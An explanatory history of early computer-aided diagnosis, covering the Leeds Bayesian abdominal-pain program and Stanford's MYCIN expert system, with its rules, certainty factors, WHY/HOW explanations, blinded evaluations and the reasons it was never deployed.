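# Why rule-based medical systems such as MYCIN gave way to neural networks, and why clinicians still distrust opaque models

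## Computer diagnosis before MYCIN, and the ideas needed to follow the story

Computer-aided diagnosis uses programs to work out a patient's likely disease from facts about the patient. Researchers have pursued it since the late 1950s. In the 1970s many built rule-based expert systems, which reach conclusions by applying IF-THEN rules taken from experts. The best known is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on infections. Few such systems entered routine care. From the 2010s neural networks took over much of the field, beginning with medical images. A neural network is a model made of many weighted sums, whose weights a computer adjusts using examples. Many clinicians object that they cannot see how these models reach their answers.

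Programs that learned from recorded cases came before the rule-based ones, and in 1971 one of them diagnosed abdominal pain more accurately than the surgeons in charge of the patients. A common account describes the history of computer diagnosis as a contest that neural networks won, and names their opacity as the main thing that still keeps them out of clinics. These early programs fit poorly with the first part of that account.

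### What a diagnostic program takes in and gives out

A diagnostic program takes in findings: the patient's symptoms, the signs a doctor notes on examination, test results and, in later systems, the pixels of a scan. It returns one or more candidate diseases, usually with a ranking score or probability for each. Some programs also suggest a treatment.

A diagnostic program needs a link from findings to diseases, which its builder can get from two sources. The builder can ask a specialist which findings point to which disease, and how strongly, and write down the answers. The other source is a file of past patients whose final diagnoses doctors have already settled, from which a computer can calculate how often each finding goes with each disease. Methods vary a good deal within these two approaches. *The Development of AI in Medicine and the Research Environment* (Fieschi, 2012) includes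 a table of early methods, which range from looking up the most similar patient in a database to IF-THEN rules and causal models of disease. Builders also commonly mix the two approaches, for example by putting an expert's guesses into a statistical formula.

### How to tell whether a program is any good

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on people whom doctors already know to be sick or healthy. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. But a doctor with a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to be sick. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have it.

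Predictive values depend on prevalence, the proportion of people tested who have the disease. Suppose 10% of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or about 47%. More than half of the positive results are false, even though the test is correct for 890 of the 1,000 people. The negative predictive value is 810 out of 830, or about 98%.

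Bayes' theorem, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same result without the head count. With a vertical bar standing for "given", it runs:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

= (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The theorem uses how often sick people have the finding to work out how often people with the finding are sick. This is useful in medicine because, as the paper *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming* points out, the available statistics are mostly sensitivities and prevalences, and seldom the probability of a disease given what the doctor has found. The theorem also shows how much a test's positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If only 1% of them have the disease, the value for the same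 test falls to about 7%.

Many programs give a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which it counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. To compare programs without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a program scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the disease's prevalence, so even a program with an excellent AUC can produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare.

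### The statistical programs of the 1960s

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a paper in *Science* on the reasoning behind medical diagnosis. According to Kulikowski's *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)* (2019), Bayes' theorem then became the main way to model a clinician's reasoning. Homer Warner in the United States and Tim de Dombal in Britain were among those who built working programs based on the theorem. The computers of the early 1960s ran jobs in batches, so doctors could not interact with them step by step. Fieschi notes that this kept the work at some distance from the bedside.

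A real patient has many findings at once, and 20 yes-or-no findings can combine in just over a million ways. To apply Bayes' theorem exactly to seven diseases, a builder would need the frequency of every combination in every disease, which is more than seven million numbers. Builders usually assumed instead that the findings were independent within each disease. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those who vomit would be just as likely as the others to have a fever. With this assumption, the builder needs only 140 frequencies, one for each finding in each disease. The program multiplies the prevalence of each disease by the frequency of each of the patient's findings in that disease, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

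Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, call this the "Simple Bayes" model. It is also called "Idiot Bayes" in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999). In the worked example, the odds of disease start at 1 to 9. A positive result is eight times as common in the sick as in the healthy (80% against 10%), so it moves the odds to 8 to 9, which is the 47% found above. A second finding of the same strength, if it is independent, moves them to 64 to 9, or 88%. But if the second finding only repeats the first, it adds no information and the right answer is still 47%. Symptoms of one illness tend to occur together, so a Simple Bayes program can easily count the same evidence twice and give a probability that is too extreme.

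Some writers also assumed that findings are independent in the whole population, not just within each disease. J. Barclay Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that this leads to a conclusion no doctor would accept. Under both assumptions, P(h | e1) × P(h | e2) = P(h | e1 and e2) × P(h), where h is the disease and e1 and e2 are two findings. If e1 proves the disease, both terms that contain e1 equal 1, leaving P(h | e2) = P(h). So if one finding is conclusive, no other independent finding can have any diagnostic value, even by itself.

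### The Leeds abdominal pain system

The most thoroughly tested early program came from the surgical department of the General Infirmary at Leeds. De Dombal, a surgeon, and his colleagues chose sudden abdominal pain because it suited the method. It is common and has few causes, doctors diagnose it mainly from the history and examination, and an operation often reveals the cause within hours. The program used Simple Bayes to divide the probability among seven categories: appendicitis, inflamed gallbladder, blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, perforated ulcer, diverticular disease, and "non-specific" pain with no identified cause.

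The probabilities came from real patients. The team also chose the program's inputs with unusual care, as *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999) describes. They checked whether doctors agreed on each candidate item, discarded those that different doctors interpreted differently, and defined the rest exactly. The clinician filled in a structured form, and a research assistant typed it into the computer.

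During eleven months of 1971, the team compared the program with the hospital's own surgeons on 304 emergency patients. The program used the data that the registrar, a surgeon in mid-training, had collected on first seeing the patient. The team withheld its output from the surgeons to avoid influencing them. The program's top-ranked disease matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. Registrars were right in 77.0%, and junior house surgeons in 72.2% of the 266 patients for whom they had recorded a diagnosis. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis (99%), while the senior clinicians identified 88%. Mistaking non-specific pain for appendicitis can lead to an unnecessary operation, and the senior clinicians made this error in 27 cases, compared with six for the program.

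The comparison put the program at a disadvantage in one respect, because senior surgeons often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as failures ten cases that the program could not have got right, because eight patients had conditions outside its list and the doctors could not agree on what to enter for the other two. But the mix of cases made it easier to score well. Almost half of the patients had non-specific pain, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored 49%.

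The results of a larger series of 552 patients, which closed in August 1972, are harder to interpret. The program scored 91.5% and the senior clinicians 81.2%, but the clinicians improved markedly during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended, the figures drifted back towards their old levels. Hasman reports that the form by itself seemed to make clinicians more accurate, probably because it made them collect more relevant facts. Disciplined questioning, with little help from Bayes' theorem, may therefore have produced some of the benefit.

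The same doubt applies to the largest study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), which followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres before and after a small computer arrived. By Hasman's account, diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65%, the rate of operations that found nothing halved, and the hospitals saved more than five million pounds. A before-and-after comparison can hardly separate the effect of the program's arithmetic from the effects of everything else that came with it. Still, few medical programs from that period have results on this scale.

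Moving the system to a new hospital took work. If family doctors refer different patients to a hospital, the prevalence of each disease there changes, and so should the program's probabilities. Doctors elsewhere also used the same clinical terms in different senses, which Hasman considers potentially dangerous, and they needed training to use the program well. Attempts to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed.

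Although the Leeds program was accurate, clinicians did not use it widely. The desktop version took five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day, and it covered only one problem. Hasman adds that doctors rarely feel they need a second opinion from a machine. In a later study of a different program, for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases. None of these reasons concerns how the Leeds program reached its answer.

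### Why researchers turned to imitating experts

While the Leeds trial was under way, a group of American researchers was losing faith in the statistical approach. In 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would augment the doctor's intellectual work and in some cases largely replace it. Schwartz already knew the work of Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had helped pioneer formal decision models in medicine. Gorry (1973) turned against these models in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, which set out their limits and argued that complex clinical problems needed something new. By the middle of the decade the leading American groups were trying to reproduce the way an expert physician reasons.

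Scarce data did much to push researchers toward relying on experts. J. Barclay Adams writes that the main practical limit on Bayes' theorem is the lack of adequate figures, and that even with the independence assumption, most realistic problems require an unmanageable number of estimates. The Leeds group was an exception because it worked with seven common categories and had a steady supply of patients whose diagnoses surgery would confirm. In most of medicine, nobody had collected the necessary figures, but researchers could interview experts who were willing to talk.

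The independence assumption was another reason to doubt simple Bayes. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker recall the dilemma they saw in 1978: a full account of how findings depend on one another would need vast numbers of probabilities even for a small problem, but assuming that everything is independent was "clearly wrong". Simple Bayes also assumes that a patient has exactly one disease, and many patients have several. Szolovits and Pauker concede that the new programs did not handle that well either.

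Probabilistic programs also gave no reasons that a doctor would recognise. A printout might give appendicitis a probability of 90% without mentioning an inflamed organ or explaining why the pain had moved. Kulikowski, who worked on such programs at Rutgers University, recalls that his group began to model the causes of glaucoma, an eye disease, step by step because probabilistic reasoning was hard to explain. The Stanford team also made intelligibility a design goal from the start. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book on the program, the physicians on the project liked rules because they could follow and criticise a chain of them.

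A result from Leeds should have made the builders of expert systems more cautious. Several researchers had proposed asking doctors to estimate probabilities, to avoid the work of large surveys. De Dombal's team tried this, and Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates than with figures from real patients. Experts may well be better at saying what follows from what than at estimating how often it does, and an expert system relies mostly on the first skill. But MYCIN's builders also asked their experts to score the strength of each piece of evidence from 1 to 10.

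### Opaque and interpretable models

Throughout the later history, clinicians wanted reasons they could recognise, a concern usually discussed as opacity. A model is opaque, or a black box, if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the output.

By that definition the Leeds program was interpretable. Each finding multiplied the odds of a disease by a fixed factor, and anyone with the table of frequencies could redo the calculation by hand. But the program gave no medical argument. The complaint that a program "gives no reasons" can therefore mean either that nobody can trace the calculation, or that the calculation is traceable but does not resemble the way doctors think. Both complaints can apply to a large neural network. Every multiplication in it can be inspected, but there may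 be millions of them, and a single weight seldom stands for anything a doctor could name.

A single rule is easy to understand, but a few hundred together are harder. One rule's conclusion serves as a condition in others, several rules of different strengths may bear on the same question, and a new rule can change the program's answers in cases the rule's author never considered. A reader can trace the few rules that applied to one patient and still have little idea what the program will do with the next. Interpretability therefore depends partly on size, and a short formula can be easier to understand than a long set of rules in plain English.

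A rule can be readable and still be false. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that hold large collections of IF-THEN entries, some of them medical. According to one non-medical entry, a man who accidentally steps on a lizard and kills it will prevail over his adversary.

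## MYCIN, 1972 to 1979: how it reasoned, explained itself and was tested

MYCIN's builders took its rules from working specialists in infectious disease, and they tested its advice more carefully than almost any other expert-system team of the period. The program grew out of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral research at Stanford. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, worked on it with Shortliffe, and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied the first medical knowledge. Nearly everything known about how the program worked internally comes from the people who built it. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the group's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* and added chapters that look back on the work, often critically.

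MYCIN's task was to choose antibiotics before anyone knew which organism was making the patient ill. The team began with bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and later added meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Either can kill quickly, and a laboratory usually needs a day or more to grow and identify the organism. Until then the doctor has to rely on clues such as how the bacteria look under a microscope, where the sample came from, and the patient's age and history. The doctor can give several powerful drugs at once, but this exposes the patient to more side effects and to secondary infections. Shortliffe divided the problem into four decisions: whether any organism is causing significant disease, what it probably is, which drugs might work against it, and which of those to give.

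### Where the rules came from

Before using rules, the team tried a semantic network, a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, but found it hard to turn even a page or two of a medical textbook into one. The two physicians, Cohen and Axline, were also not used to analysing their own reasoning. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of the 1984 book, asking them to tell everything they knew was useless. The programmers made progress by discussing particular difficult cases and pressing the physicians to justify each question and decision. Each justification gave the programmers a small piece of knowledge they could write as a rule.

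Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, printed several of these rules. Rule 037, in paraphrase, runs:

> If the organism has not been identified with certainty, and it is a Gram-negative rod that grows in the presence of oxygen, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

"Gram-negative" is one of the two main results of a standard dye test for bacteria, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion.

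The program stored the rule as a short expression in the programming language LISP. The team built all the rules from about 60 standard parts and attached an English phrase to each part, so the program could print any rule in slightly stilted English. It could also search its rules, for example to find every one that bore on an organism's identity. The knowledge base held 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Because it was separate from the program that applied it, the team could add a rule without rewriting anything else.

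### From the goal back to a question

MYCIN worked by backward chaining. It started with a question to settle, looked for rules that could settle it, and then tried to establish the conditions of those rules in the same way. The starting point was always Rule 092, the "goal rule". In outline, if there is an organism that needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that may work and choose the best. Shortliffe traces what happens next:

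1. The program must find out whether any organism needs treatment. Rule 090 can establish this for an organism that is causing significant disease.
2. The program has no organisms on file yet, so it asks the doctor whether the laboratory has grown any. Suppose it has grown one.
3. The program must now find out whether this organism is significant. Five rules bear on that. One of them, Rule 038, treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
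4. To use Rule 038, the program needs to know where the sample came from. It has no rule for working that out, so it asks the doctor.

If the doctor types "blood", the program follows the chain of rules forward again. Blood is normally sterile, so the organism is probably significant and probably needs treatment, and the program can then try to identify it.

MYCIN prompted the doctor for laboratory results and used its rules to infer them only if the doctor answered "unknown". For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant from the skin, it tried its rules before prompting the doctor. If one condition of a rule failed, the program skipped the remaining conditions and any questions they would have raised. It kept trying rules after one succeeded, because most rules gave only partial support to a conclusion and others might add to that support or count against it. To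 avoid circular reasoning, it skipped any rule that depended on a fact it was already trying to establish.

Pure backward chaining annoyed physicians. The program asked questions in the order it tried its rules, but physicians expected to give the basic facts about a culture as soon as it came up. The team therefore made MYCIN ask for certain facts immediately, at the risk of asking a few unnecessary questions.

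van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives excerpts from a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The doctor did not know the organism's identity, but reported a Gram-negative rod that had probably entered through the gut. After about 50 questions MYCIN listed four possible organisms. It recommended one drug that would cover all of them, gentamicin, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days, with a warning to change the dose if the patient's kidneys were failing.

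### Certainty factors

Cohen and Axline often used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they stated what they knew. The programmers first planned to express these as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem, but they gradually stopped treating the numbers as probabilities and settled on certainty factors, which range from -1 to 1. A certainty factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, -1 means that it rules the conclusion out, and 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is in balance. Every fact about the patient had a certainty factor, and so did most rules. The exceptions, about 60 of the 500 rules in the later version, only did calculations or stored text to print. A doctor who was unsure of an answer could add a whole number from -10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe explains that whole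 numbers were simpler to enter and discouraged doctors from comparing them with probabilities.

When two rules support the same conclusion, with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined factor = X + Y × (1 − X)

The second piece of evidence closes a fraction Y of the gap between X and certainty. If one rule supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.7 and another with 0.4, the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, regardless of which rule applies first. Two factors against a conclusion combine in the same way, with a minus sign in front of the result.

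For conflicting evidence, where one factor is positive and the other negative, the formula is:

combined factor = (X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. If a third rule counts against streptococcus with a factor of -0.4, it exactly cancels the earlier 0.4, and the 0.82 becomes 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7.

This formula dates from about 1977. Before that, MYCIN kept separate totals for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, explains why the team gave this up. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, but one opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so a single opposing rule could cancel any number of supporting ones, which sometimes led the program to wrong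 conclusions. With the newer formula, the same evidence gives more than 0.99.

The remaining formula covers chained rules, where the conclusion of one rule is a condition of the next:

factor of the conclusion = factor of the rule × factor of its conditions

MYCIN multiplies the strength of a rule by the certainty of its condition. If a rule with a strength of 0.5 has streptococcus, at 0.82, as its only condition, its conclusion gets 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN uses the least certain one. If Gram-negative is at 1, rod-shaped at 0.8 and growth in oxygen at 0.6, the conditions together count as 0.6. Rule 037 has a strength of 0.8, so the Enterobacteriaceae get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If any condition is at 0.2 or below, the rule fails. The team chose that cut-off by trial, mainly to stop the program from asking more questions about weak leads.

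Some certainty factors combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss it. Several organisms can cause infection in a burned patient, for example, but the rule for burns favoured *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who read the rule could not tell how much of the number reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger. The scheme also had mathematical faults, which Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

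The exact values of the certainty factors mattered less than one might expect. In 1979 William Clancey, a student on the project, and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases from the team's formal evaluation, rounding the rules' certainty factors to coarser and coarser scales. With ten steps between 0 and 1, a factor could be 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while with two steps it could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

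| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even on the crudest scale, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. MYCIN's chains of rules were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so the combining formulas had little effect. One drug also covers many organisms, so an error in the diagnosis does not always change the treatment. The drug choices seem to have depended mostly on the medical content of the rules, at least in these ten cases.

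The group had argued about this in 1976, in emails that the chapter reprints. Victor Yu, the physician who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them very small factors, such as 0.05 or 0.1, which had to add up to cross the 0.2 cut-off. Clancey accepted that larger factors could vary without much effect, but objected that small ones near the cut-off could decide whether other rules applied. Yu replied that the meningitis rules were sensitive to the numbers. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse. The 1979 experiment gives less reason to worry about precise values, because no treatment changed even though rounding to five steps would presumably have turned a factor of 0.05 into zero. It does not settle Aikins's question about adding new rules to a set that one physician had carefully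 balanced.

### What WHY and HOW returned

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding programming errors. Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code of the rule the program was working on. At the weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the same rule in English would help a physician understand why the program was asking a question. They were then persuaded that explanation deserved serious effort by Anthony Gorry, who argued in a 1973 paper that a program must give reasons for its actions in terms a physician can understand. Randall Davis, a student who joined the project at about this time, turned RULE into WHY and added HOW, as *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts.

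*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints an exchange that shows both commands. MYCIN has asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It reports having already established that the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, then prints the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. This is a later version of Rule 037, to which the team had added the hospital condition. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one level and explains that the category will help to identify the organism. Further WHYs would lead up to the goal of treatment.

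The doctor can use HOW to trace a conclusion back to its grounds. The doctor asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the organism growing only without oxygen. The doctor then asks how it established that the organism is Gram-negative. MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

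The program could answer in this way because it recorded the consultation as a tree. For every fact it had tried to establish, the tree held the question it had asked or the rules it had tried and, for each rule that failed, the condition responsible. The program could therefore also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. In one of van Melle's examples, a doctor asks after a consultation why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. It answers that Rule 033 could have led to streptococcus but requires a round organism, and this one was not round. The program interpreted such free-text questions by looking for keywords, which worked tolerably well because the vocabulary of infectious disease is limited. But it could not follow a conversation, so the doctor had to state each question in full.

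These explanations accurately reflected the program's reasoning, since MYCIN printed the same rules it had used. At first it could not explain its choice of drug in the same way, because the team could not express that procedure fully as rules and wrote it as ordinary program code. For each likely organism, the program looked up how often various drugs had worked against it in Stanford's own laboratory. Gentamicin, for instance, stopped 96% of *Pseudomonas* samples. The program then checked for reasons not to give a drug to the patient, and tried to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible. A few years later Clancey rewrote this part so that the program could explain it too, though much of it remained an ordinary procedure.

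### What the commands could not give

Clancey found a deeper gap in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. The tutoring program, GUIDON, used the same explanation commands, and in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports that he was surprised by how little they helped students. MYCIN could interpret WHY only as a question about which rule needed a fact and what that rule helped to establish, but a student who asks why usually wants to know why the rule is true.

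One of Clancey's examples is a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN linked the age to the drug without this explanation, so if a doctor had asked for the reason, the program could only have printed the rule again. Another rule raises the suspicion of *E. coli* and two other bacteria when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids. MYCIN also lacked the reason for this rule, which is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

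The printed chain of reasoning could even look backwards to a doctor. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. Asked why, it answers that this will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. Asked why again, it answers that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids. A doctor would look up whether the patient was taking steroids and infer the rest. The people who wrote the rules had included these links so that one "no" would save several further questions, but the program could not distinguish such shortcuts from medical reasoning.

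MYCIN also could not explain why it worked in a particular order. It tried the rules for a given question in numerical order, the order in which the team had typed them in. If it checked for alcoholism before steroids, that was usually the only reason. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often did reflect a plan, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking which kind, but the rule's author had not recorded that plan.

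The programmers could not simply have collected good causal explanations from the experts, who often had none ready. Clancey observes that physicians often cannot say why a rule they follow is correct, or take so long to give a reason that they were clearly not using it. Some of their reasons are also false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Later research discredited that explanation, but the sign remained useful.

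Clancey wrote a small program that gave causal explanations for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and produces symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium was that alcoholics have weak defences and may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs. But Clancey advised against rebuilding the diagnostic rules around these causes, because a doctor can seldom confirm that each step has happened and often infers the organism's route from the diagnosis. In his account, experts diagnose mainly by association and use causes to check that everything fits.

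MYCIN was easier to understand than the Leeds program, which gave doctors only probabilities. A physician could follow MYCIN's steps in English and object to any of them, but had to know the medicine already to judge whether a step was sound.

### Two tests in which the judges knew

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia through MYCIN, and Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed, but the team wanted better evidence than their approval. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the team chose expert opinion as the standard for a right answer, so MYCIN would count as correct if the experts agreed with it, even when both turned out to be wrong. The organism that the laboratory eventually grows is an obvious alternative, but it may be one that no sensible doctor would have expected. The patient's recovery is no better as a standard, because some patients die on the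 correct drug or recover on the wrong one.

Shortliffe ran the first study for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious disease specialists and trainees at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75% of it. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout of questions and answers, and they seemed to judge the computer more strictly than they would have judged a colleague. Critics also pointed out that the reviewers worked at the hospital where the team had built the program.

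For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited five judges from Stanford and five from other centres, gave them copies of the patients' charts and paid them a small fee. Some still took more than a year to return their forms. The team had improved the rules considerably in the meantime, but the approval rate was again about 75%. The judges still knew that the advice came from a computer, and this influenced some of their comments. One wrote that the machine lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

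The team had hoped to reach 90% before using MYCIN on real patients. But nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of one another's advice, so nobody could tell whether 75% was a poor score or close to the best anyone could get. The third study was designed to find out, with judges who would not know that a computer was involved.

### The blinded meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues published their test of MYCIN, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult-to-diagnose patients with meningitis from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculosis and of fungal, viral and bacterial infection, with no more than three viral cases. The team wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the point of treatment.

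Each case received ten prescriptions. MYCIN produced one from the case summary alone, and another was the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from people at Stanford with no connection to the project: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a senior trainee in the same field (a "fellow"), a resident and a medical student. They worked from the same summaries, could use any textbooks and had no time limit. Eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then received the summaries and the prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that a program had written one of them. Each specialist wrote down their own choice of treatment and rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

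That gave each prescriber 80 ratings. The table counts the first two categories together as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings that were acceptable | Cases (of 10) in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 2 in total |
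| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings, and the best faculty specialist received 50. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed by more than chance would explain, but the group included a student who scored 30%, so the result is weak evidence that MYCIN was better than the leading specialists. It is much stronger evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as they did.

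The study also suggests that the program's strength lay in catching infections a doctor might not think of. Five of the seven missed infections were in one patient with tuberculous meningitis, and one subtle clue was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission. Yu and colleagues point out that a doctor has to think of a disease to recognise it, while a program checks for a rare disease every time once someone has entered the rules for it. The physicians who treated the ten patients missed nothing either, but they did it by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

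In all three of its failures, MYCIN recommended penicillin alone where judges preferred a combination of drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. In one of these cases, four of the eight judges had also chosen penicillin alone, and the other four rated it unacceptable.

The judges disagreed this much throughout the study. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student, reanalysed the ratings in 1979 and found that two judges, on average, agreed about whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, which made the 75% from the earlier studies look respectable. Letsinger also used the judges' own treatments to score them against one another, wherever a judge's choice matched one of the ten prescriptions. They averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. These scores may be too high, because they leave out nine treatments that matched none of the prescriptions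 and were the judges' most unusual choices. Even so, they qualify the claim that MYCIN outperformed the experts. It scored higher than the Stanford specialists in the study, but only about as high as the middle of a group of national authorities.

The researchers had an interest in the study's outcome, and by Clancey's later account two of them, Yu and Larry Fagan, were the main writers of the meningitis rules. But the design included some safeguards against bias. An outsider chose the cases, the judges did not know the source of each prescription, and the team did not modify the program for the test.

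The study had clear limits. It included only ten patients, which Yu and colleagues attributed to the time needed to judge 100 prescriptions. The patients were chosen to be varied and difficult, so the results do not show how MYCIN would have done on a hospital's usual patients. The program worked from written summaries, so a doctor had already examined each patient and someone had already decided which facts to record. The acceptability ratings were meant to cover only the choice of drugs. The team asked the judges about doses separately, but did not ask them to assess MYCIN's diagnoses or explanations. No patient in the study was treated on MYCIN's advice. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program, what it would cost and whether it would improve patient care. MYCIN never entered routine use, so nobody could measure its effect on patients.

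## Why MYCIN never reached the wards, and what doctors said they wanted

The Stanford team meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of their 1984 book, says that the program was fully working and that a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. It says the team held back because they expected doctors to reject MYCIN for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice. People who retell the story often give other explanations, either that nobody knew who would be liable for a program's bad advice or that doctors would not trust a machine with medical decisions.

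### Why the team stopped in 1978

Doctors did not feel they needed MYCIN. The team had figures showing that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose them. Shortliffe and Clancey point out in *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984) that evidence that doctors as a group do poorly will not necessarily convince any one of them that they need help. The team's own hospital was also an awkward place to look for users, because doctors at a teaching hospital may need less help with antibiotics than others, or may not want it. The builders admit in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book, that they ended up designing largely for doctors outside universities, whom they did not meet from day to day.

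Most clinicians who wanted advice would rather have phoned a specialist than find a free terminal, log on to MYCIN and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when that machine was busy the program paused between questions, so a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Adding medical knowledge made consultations even longer, because the number of questions grew with the knowledge base.

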